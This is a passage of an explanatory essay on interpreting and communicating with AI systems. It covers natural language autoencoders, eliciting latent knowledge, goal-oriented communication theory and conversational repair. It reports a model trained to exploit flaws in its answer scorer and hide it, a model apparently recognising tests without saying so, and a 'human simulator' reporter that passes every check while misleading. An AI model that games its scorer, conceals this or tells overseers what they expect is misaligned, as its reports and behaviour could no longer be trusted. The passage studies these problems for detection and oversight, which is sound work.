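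The usual score doesn't penalise such labels, since "plural nouns" may predict all 101 features well. McCann proposes a test in which a judge uses the label to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one instead. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

Changing a feature and watching what the model does is a stronger check, because the result doesn't depend on the label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But experiments like this take a lot of human effort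 for each prompt.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in English, without a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate predictions.

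The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Suppose a robot's activation is a single number, and four cups of increasing size produce 1, 3, 7 and 9. The verbalizer writes "small" for the first two cups and "large" for the other two. The reconstructor turns "small" into 2 and "large" into 8, so the squared error is always 1. The activations' average squared distance from their mean of 5 is 10, so the score is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The word carries one of the two bits needed to identify the cup.

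This score measures loss through a channel made of words. The reconstructor receives only the description, so by the data processing inequality a high score shows that the words carried a lot of information. A low score is less conclusive, because the reconstructor may have failed to use information in the description. NLAs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training an NLA takes a lot of computing power. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained for, with little loss in the score.

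### A high score with the words swapped

If the verbalizer in the cup example swapped "small" and "large", and the reconstructor learned to undo the swap, the score would still be 0.9, but a person reading the descriptions would get the size wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. Even a perfect score therefore can't guarantee that a reader gets the right meaning.

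Two features of the training help keep the words in ordinary English. Before the main stage, both copies train on summaries of the source texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two publicly released NLAs, but the convention did not explain the study's main failures.

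The score can also ignore useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The word "horizontal" rules out two directions, so it supplies 1 bit. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore zero with or without the word, and the verbalizer gets no reward for including it.

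### How much of a description to believe

NLA descriptions contain many false details. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the text is about someone's real name, but gives three different wrong names. In four publicly released NLAs, more than 75% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. That figure may overstate the problem, because a true statement about the model's own processing could also lack support in the text.

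The same descriptions were still informative enough for a judge model, using only the description, to pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and that claims were also more often true when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

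More training doesn't reliably reduce the errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that, in three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to predict a range of possible activations instead of one. It kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

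In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried the more direct remedy of having a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it for longer made them vague. They also found that some abilities peaked early. For example, descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

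Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. The false accounts changed one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A judge model scored 12% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, where 0% is the score with a description of a different conversation and 100% is perfect. With the conversation itself, the judge scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions worked much better for identifying which conversation they came from, so they usually convey the topic but lose the details that separate two similar accounts.

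An NLA can make the information in a conversation easier to use, though it can't add to it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the information, but Qwen couldn't report it when asked directly.

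### New words for a model's concepts

Feature labels and NLA descriptions both rely on existing words, which may not fit a model's concepts. In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), they see interpretability as a communication problem between people and machines, which each have concepts the other doesn't easily understand.

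Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They gave the model a made-up word and trained only that word's embedding, on 2,100 examples. In each example, a request ended with "Give me a ___ answer" and the reply showed the concept, such as flattery or brevity.

To score a word, they measured how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the examples. Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that reduced replies to 22 sentences would close half the gap. They also asked the model what each new word meant, then put its answer into the request in place of the word.

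| What the request contains | Share of the gap closed, average of seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The model's own description of the word | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym it offered | 39% |
| The first synonym it offered | 25% |

The drop from 92% to 83% also measures how much is lost when a concept is put into words, but it is based on behaviour instead of reconstruction. The loss was much larger for some concepts. For example, a new word for answers that use "like" very often closed the whole gap, but the model's description of that word closed only 32%.

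A description can pass this test by working on a model even if it makes no sense to a person. For the word that meant a single-sentence answer, Gemma gave the synonym "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since few people would guess that it means "brief".

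In most of the experiment, meaning also passed from people to the model. People chose concepts such as flattery and brevity, and the model could read the new words but not write them. One word, however, stood for something without an ordinary name, the kind of reply to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Even if a word for such a concept worked, a person could use it in a request without knowing what it meant, and would still have to learn its meaning from a description or examples.

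### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

Chess offers evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters using prototype positions that illustrate each concept. All four got better at solving such positions.

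All four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts, which suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but four people are too few to show how often the teaching works. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16, so the result is compatible with teaching that helps only about half of all grandmasters. Scores can also rise through practice or because later positions are easier. A comparison group that studied ordinary positions would help separate these effects from learning AlphaZero's concepts.

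The participants were also among the best players in the world, so the result is little evidence of how beginners would do. A player who solves a position may not have the same concept as AlphaZero, because a different idea could lead to the same move. But chess provides an independent check on whether a move is good. This check is a natural sensing function, a test people can use to find out whether they have met their goal. People who question an AI system about things they can't observe often have no such test.

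### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

Suppose the robot with the gas sensor has to answer "Is this milk fit to drink today?" and the woman trains it by marking its answers right or wrong. It might learn to translate its sensor readings or to predict what she would conclude from the smell.

| Actual state | Reporter that translates | Reporter that predicts her view |
|---|---|---|
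| Good for days | Yes | Yes |
| About to turn | Yes | Yes |
| Contaminated, smells fine | No | Yes |
| Sour but fit for baking | No | No |
| Rotten | No | No |

If no contaminated bottle comes up in training, the two reporters give identical answers, so even a million marks would give her no information about which one she has. If a contaminated bottle does come up and she judges it by smell, she marks the honest answer as wrong.

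Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses their terms for the two reporters, the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI system can learn to predict, any system that is optimal in every situation by the evaluator's standard will be a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either kind of reporter. This holds for any training method that responds only to behaviour and does not otherwise favour one capable system over another.

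The second theorem shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed. Training might still favour the translator, for instance if translating is simpler than modelling the woman. Better checks also help. If one bottle in a thousand is contaminated, she would need to send about 3,000 random bottles to a laboratory to have a 95% chance of including a contaminated one. Some questions, however, have no equivalent of a laboratory test.

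*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model has to extrapolate, and more than one way of extrapolating may fit the training examples.

### Reading knowledge that a model doesn't report

Another approach is to look inside the model, since the two reporters can give the same answers for different reasons. To test such methods, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the model's answers don't reveal it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a model that can answer as a truthful or an untruthful persona. While the untruthful persona is answering, a researcher might still be able to read the truthful persona's knowledge from the activations.

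Researchers can also train a secret into a model and then try to extract it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. These oracles recovered facts and harmful tendencies that the other model had acquired in extra training, even when its input didn't mention them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could question the model and read NLA descriptions of its activations identified the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data. However, the NLA had started as a copy of this model, so its verbalizer already had some knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Some of its descriptions may have come from that knowledge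 instead of from the activations.

NLAs also suggest that models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never said so. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers changed the activations or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation tracking artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The experiments show that the model distinguishes artificial-looking prompts from realistic ones, but not that it believes it is being tested.

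Researchers can test whether a hint in the prompt influences a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by running the model with and without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, even if the model never mentions the hint. Denamganaï found that a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to activations, could detect this influence in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its effect.

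Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the results much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe shows that activations can contain this information, at least in two other models, so in those cases it was lost when the activations were put into words.

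The NLA's training may contribute to this. The verbalizer first learned to write from summaries of the source texts, which Claude wrote after being prompted to imagine what a language model reading each text must be thinking about. The verbalizer therefore started out by imitating an outside reader's guess, much like the reporter that predicts the woman's view. Friedl and colleagues' theorems don't apply directly to the NLA's training, because it doesn't depend on people marking answers.

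All these tests use secrets that researchers planted or facts they could check another way. They are also easier than the full problem because the questions use terms that people already understand. Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. Natural latents guarantee in some cases that a concept can be translated. Without such a guarantee, even an honest reporter may have no good answer. For example, a robot that lacks the woman's concept of the good cup has no belief to report when she asks whether it has put that cup away.

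## Detecting and repairing misunderstanding

Being able to check the result of a request can make up for a great deal of missing shared language. For example, a woman who doubts that her robot has put the good cup away can open the cupboard and look. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* describes a tourist who asks for directions in a city where she doesn't know the language. She can't learn the whole language this way, because most of its words never come up in directions, but she doesn't need to. If she can recognise her destination, she can guess what the words mean, follow the directions, and try another guess if she ends up somewhere else. If she can't recognise it, she never finds out that she misunderstood.

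The search for the right interpretation can be short if the speaker uses few words. A resident giving directions to someone who doesn't know the language can help by saying only "straight, straight, straight, then right" and leaving out the potholes and the tall building. If the listener knows that the three unfamiliar words mean "straight on", "left" and "right", there are only six ways to match words to meanings.

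### A user, a server and a referee

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) formalizes this idea. In one example, a computer needs to print a picture but has no information about which format the printer accepts. The model has a user, who has a goal, and a server, which might help achieve it. Both can act on an environment and observe parts of it. A referee judges from the environment alone whether the user has achieved the goal.

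The referee is needed because the user and the server may speak any language, so their messages can't define the goal. The referee checks only where the tourist is standing. For the woman at the kitchen table, it checks which cup is in her hand.

In practice, a translator is good for a given server and goal if a user achieves that goal when it translates every message to and from the server. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, accepts that the theory goes from Weaver's Level A to Level C and skips Level B, which concerns meaning. He cites Quine's "gavagai" argument as a reason not to try to learn the other side's full codebook.

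A server counts as helpful if at least one user could achieve the goal with it. A printer that works with somebody's computer is helpful in this sense, even if it doesn't work with anyone else's. Goldreich and colleagues asked when a user can follow a single strategy that succeeds with every helpful server, without knowing in advance which server they have.

### Safe and viable checks

The user can't see the referee's verdict, so it has to rely on a sensing function, a yes-or-no test of what it observes. The test is safe if a "yes" almost always means that the user has achieved the goal. It is viable with a given server if the user has some strategy that produces a "yes". A test that always gives "yes" is viable but unsafe, and one that always gives "no" is safe but not viable.

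Juba describes a user who controls a warehouse robot over a network and wants it to move some goods. The user uses a camera to test whether the goods were delivered, so the test may miss a successful delivery if a shelf blocks the view. That is acceptable as long as the user can still get a "yes", for example by clearing the view or having another robot confirm the delivery.

The main theorem concerns finite goals, which the user pursues once and then stops. For a given set of servers, a strategy that succeeds with all of them exists if and only if there is a sensing function that is safe for the whole set and viable with each server.

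Such a test is sufficient because a user can list every possible strategy, try them in turn, and stop at the first "yes". Viability means that some strategy on the list will produce a "yes", and safety means that the "yes" is correct. The test is also necessary, because any strategy that succeeds with every server in the set eventually stops, and has achieved the goal when it does. Checking whether it has stopped is therefore itself a safe and viable test.

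The second half of the proof also shows that the test can be trivial. Someone who knows which format her printer accepts can send the file without checking that it printed, and for that one printer "I have sent the file" is a safe test. Checking the result becomes necessary only when the possible partners differ enough.

Success must also remain possible after a wrong guess. The tourist can walk back to where she started, but a robot that has thrown away the good cup can't retrieve it once the rubbish has been collected. Juba mentions NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which failed because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Trying each system in turn would not have been possible in flight.

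Some goals go on indefinitely, like keeping a printer working for years. In the theory, such a goal is achieved if the number of failures is finite. Sensing is still sufficient but no longer necessary, because some strategies eventually succeed without any useful feedback. That is a weak kind of success, since there is no limit on the number of failures before then.

### A check against confusion is a check against deceit

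Goldreich and colleagues proved that designing a test that is safe with every possible helpful partner is no easier than designing one that also resists useless or deceptive partners.

Suppose the test gives a false "yes" with a useless server. One can then design a second server that acts like a good server when a message starts with a certain long string of zeros, and otherwise behaves exactly like the useless one. The second server is helpful, because a user who sends the zeros succeeds. But a user who doesn't send them gets only the useless behaviour, and the test gives the same false "yes", so it is unsafe with a helpful server too.

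*Universal Semantic Communication* (Sudan, 2009) contrasts this setting, where the user merely doesn't understand the server, with cryptography, where the user doesn't trust it. The theorem shows that when the range of possible servers is wide enough, a user who doesn't understand the server needs the same protection as one who doesn't trust it. But the proof depends on including very odd servers, so someone who knows that her assistant speaks ordinary English and has no secret passphrase can manage with a weaker test.

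### The price of guessing

Trying every strategy can take too long to be practical. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a password of ℓ bits. The server is still helpful, because a user who knows the password succeeds. A user who doesn't know it has to guess, and each wrong guess rules out only one of the 2^ℓ possibilities. The chance of having found a randomly chosen password after m guesses is at most m/2^ℓ, so it is at most one half after 2^(ℓ−1) guesses. If every failed round counts as an error, the average number of errors is therefore at least 2^(ℓ−2), which is 262,144 for a password of only 20 bits.

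No strategy avoids this overhead in general. Goldreich and colleagues present their search as proof that success is possible and don't recommend using it in practice. They suggest starting with the most plausible interpretations, so that a user whose first guess is right has no overhead.

More frequent feedback can greatly reduce the number of mistakes needed to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the tourist's directions use ten unfamiliar words, each meaning either left or right, and she has to interpret all ten correctly to arrive. There are 1,024 possible interpretations. If she only learns at the end of each walk whether she followed the directions correctly, she may fail 1,023 times before she succeeds. But if a passer-by shakes his head whenever she takes a wrong turn, each mistake teaches her what one word means, so she makes at most ten mistakes.

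Juba and Vempala show in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that, when a goal consists of many one-round tasks with almost immediate feedback, finding a strategy that works is the same problem as learning an unknown rule while making few mistakes. Efficient methods exist when the rule is simple enough, but few kinds of rule qualify if the feedback is only "right" or "wrong". Feedback that also shows how far off an answer was can make much richer rules learnable.

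Shared expectations help too, as they do when two sides with different priors exchange coded messages. Juba describes an approach from his work with Sudan in which the designer makes a server work quickly with most of the users he or she has in mind. The real user then tries strategies at random from those that seem natural to her. Suppose 90% of the requests the designer had in mind work, and the probability of any group of requests differs by at most 30 percentage points between the designer's expectations and the user's habits. Then at least 60% of her requests work, and if her tries are independent, she needs at most about 1.7 on average. If the difference reaches 90 points, the guarantee disappears.

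Juba and Vempala also found that an efficient strategy for a whole class of servers can exist only if servers that the user can't tell apart share some expectation about their users. The password-protected servers share no such expectation, because each expects a different password.

Juba suggests in his doctoral thesis, *Universal semantic communication*, that this approach is closely related to the design of good user interfaces. A printer with a button marked "print" works for strangers because its designer guessed what strangers would try. A language model trained on human writing has a similar advantage, because its training text includes the ways people usually ask for things.

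### When the answer can't be checked

Sometimes the user needs help to answer a hard question. Sudan's 2009 slides present his 2008 proof with Juba that a user with modest computing power can get correct answers to the hardest problems in PSPACE from any helpful server, whatever language the server uses. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem.

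The user guesses both an interpretation and an answer, then tests them together. The test is an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions that a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. If the test fails, the interpretation or the answer was wrong, and the user tries another combination.

For problems outside PSPACE, no user can reach the right answer with every helpful server. Sudan considers a server that misunderstands the user and so always gives whichever reply will end the conversation soonest. A computer with polynomial memory could predict these replies, and therefore the answer the user ends up accepting. If the user were always right, that computer could solve the problem too, and the problem would be in PSPACE. Misunderstanding alone can therefore make the user fail, even if the server knows the answer and is willing to share it.

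Most questions that people ask AI systems don't fit neatly into these classes, but the main theorem still applies. If a woman asks an assistant to translate a contract into a language she can't read, she can't check the translation herself, so she needs to know enough about the assistant to rule out partners that would mislead her. If she can't rule them out, no way of asking will reliably get her a correct translation.

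One way she could improve her position is to look for a check that is easier than the task. Juba describes a user with little memory who hands a long calculation to a powerful server and asks for a record of every step. The user then checks steps at random, so they need to hold only a small part of the record at a time. For the contract, she could ask a second person to translate a few clauses back.

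She could also try the assistant on cases where she knows the answer. Goldreich and colleagues study a version of this called exploration, in which the user runs small practice tasks to expose a bad strategy before it spoils a large task. Practice works if failures on the tasks that matter also show up in practice. A reporter that predicts what its evaluator will believe, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, breaks this condition. It passes every check she can make, so her test is viable but unsafe.

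*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that in conversations with language models only the human can enforce correctness, and that more capable models don't change this. The argument concerns who sets the standards and bears responsibility. A model can still help meet those standards, for instance by detecting that a request has two likely readings and asking which one the user meant.

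### "The next left"

Throughout a conversation, people check that they understand each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people keep adding to their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share, through a process called grounding. According to Abbaschian's summary of their 1991 account, a listener needs to understand each contribution only well enough for the purpose at hand.

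Suppose a passenger says "take the next left" just before a side street. The driver starts to turn into it, but the passenger meant the street after that, because she thinks of the nearer one as "this left". The driver heard her correctly, and both know what "next" and "left" mean.

If the driver had asked "this one here?", the one-bit answer would have prevented the wrong turn. It could also have settled their terms for the rest of the journey, with "this left" meaning the nearest street and "the next left" the one after. In 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described reference as a process in which one person proposes a way to refer to something and the other accepts, refines or repairs it. Once they had agreed, the driver would not need to ask again at later junctions, as long as both people remembered the terms. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier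 ones would have to settle the same terms each time.

Acceptance can also come too early. If the driver only says "OK", the passenger learns nothing about which street he has in mind, because he would say "OK" in either case. In terms of sensing functions, his "OK" is an unsafe test. His indicator light is a better test, because it comes on at a different moment for each street and the passenger can still object before he turns.

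Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair, an attempt to fix a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding, about once every 1.4 minutes. Speakers generally prefer to correct themselves. The pace of conversation may make repairs more necessary. The typical gap between turns is at most 300 milliseconds, but planning even a one-word reply takes at least 600, so people begin to plan their answers before the other person has finished.

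Some misunderstandings still escape notice. In the Map Task, one person guides another along a route, but their maps differ slightly. A 2026 analysis of about 13,000 expressions from these conversations recorded separately what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. People could appear to agree while thinking of different landmarks, especially when their maps showed different numbers of the same landmark. A language model did much of the annotation, so Abbaschian treats the findings as suggestive.

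### Where the fault lies

A misunderstanding can have many causes, and the best repair depends on the cause. Abbaschian compared work from nine fields and identified eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding, which operate at eight points in an exchange. The examples in the table use the car and the kitchen.

| Point in the exchange | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a meaning | The speaker hasn't settled what she means | She asks for "something for the guests" before deciding between cups and glasses |
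| Estimating what the other knows | She assumes too much shared knowledge, or ignores the other's viewpoint | She tells a visitor to turn "where the bakery used to be" |
| Choosing words | The wording fits two readings | "The next left" |
| Using the medium | The link removes or changes useful cues | She points at a cup during a phone call |
| Settling what the words refer to | The two sides pick different things, or one takes an unshared fact for granted | She says "put the kettle back", but the robot doesn't know that anyone moved it |
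| Inferring the purpose | The listener misses what she implies, or what kind of act it is | The robot answers "yes" to "can you reach that cup?" and stays where it is |
| Judging the other's attitude | The listener blames character or motive | She takes a short "which one?" for impatience |
| Repairing | Nobody checks or corrects | The driver says "OK" and turns |

Most of these mechanisms create misunderstandings, but problems with the medium and with judging attitudes mainly make existing ones worse, and failed repair can leave them unnoticed. The categories can overlap. For example, "the next left" allows two readings, and the driver and passenger also take it to mean different streets. The classification helps locate a fault but does not measure how often each kind occurs.

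A small misunderstanding can be harder to repair than a large one when it is harder to notice. If a woman asks a robot for coffee and it brings a saucepan, she notices immediately. If it brings decaffeinated coffee, she may never find out, or may only wonder later why she is tired.

A correction passes through the same chain as the original message, so the same fault can distort it. Suppose the robot that reverses left and right reaches for the wrong cup. The woman says "further left", and it moves further to her right. She can see this and try something else, such as pointing. If she were giving instructions by text, without a view of the table, she would see neither mistake.

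Abbaschian also mentions two ways people and machines fail to repair misunderstandings, both of which the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described in 1987. In a false alarm, the system reports a problem that doesn't exist. In a garden path, an error stays hidden until its source is hard to reconstruct. An unsafe test allows garden paths, and a test that raises too many false alarms may never give the user the "yes" she needs.

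### When a machine should ask

A robot that asked about every possible ambiguity would be exhausting to live with. Abbaschian's formal model treats interpretation as a decision in which the listener weighs how likely each reading is and how much a mistake would cost. The same reasoning can be applied to clarifying questions. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(probability of a mistake) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of asking)

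Suppose answering a question takes five seconds of the woman's attention, and the robot is 90% sure which cup she wants. If fetching the wrong one would waste 20 seconds of her time, the expected loss from guessing is two seconds, so the robot should fetch the cup without asking. If it is 90% sure that the good cup can go in the dishwasher, and a ruined cup would take her an hour to replace, the expected loss is 360 seconds, so it should ask.

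This rule works only if the robot's confidence is accurate. If the robot is 99.9% confident about the dishwasher, the expected loss falls to 3.6 seconds and it won't ask, even if it is wrong. As Abbaschian notes, a listener can be very confident in a meaning the speaker never intended. Clarifying questions therefore can't catch the misunderstandings in which the listener is most confident.

Training could also discourage models from asking clarifying questions that are worth asking. Suppose 80% of the people who type a certain request mean one thing and 20% mean another. A model that always assumes the common meaning satisfies the 80% with its first reply, while a model that asks satisfies nobody until its second. Someone who rates only first replies may well prefer the guess, regardless of the problems a wrong guess would cause later. Ratings of whole conversations, based on whether people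 got what they wanted, would take into account the mistakes that asking prevents. How strongly this affects a particular model depends on how its developers collect the ratings.

People are less inclined to correct machines than other people. Abbaschian describes a 2016 experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie in which participants talked with a conversational agent, either through a text interface or through a person who spoke the agent's words aloud. Participants started fewer repairs when they used text, and fewer still when they knew the words came from an agent. Conversational agents have improved greatly since then, so the difference may have changed. The finding concerns participants' willingness to start repairs, which they may have been perfectly able to do.

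When AI agents pass messages to one another, there may be no person present to object. Abbaschian cites a 2025 taxonomy that lists communication breakdown between agents as one of three main categories of failure in systems made of several language models.

Goldreich and colleagues conclude from their theorems that systems should be designed to let users sense whether they are making progress. For example, an assistant can show the user a letter before sending it, and a robot can hold up a cup before filling it. The robot can also confirm the request in words by asking "the one with the gold rim?", because it would have asked a different question if it had chosen another cup.

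The speaker can also build a check into her message. Juba describes a computer network whose message format might change without warning. Each message carries a short tag calculated from its contents, so that devices can detect their own decoding errors. If a device decodes a message wrongly, the tag will almost certainly not match the decoded contents. This works if both ends share the rule for calculating the tag and the change in format is simple enough.

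Ordinary speech allows a rougher version of this. If the woman asks for "the left cup, next to the sugar", the robot that reverses left and right looks at the cup on its own left and finds no sugar beside it. This mismatch gives the robot a reason to ask, although it can't yet identify which word it has misunderstood.
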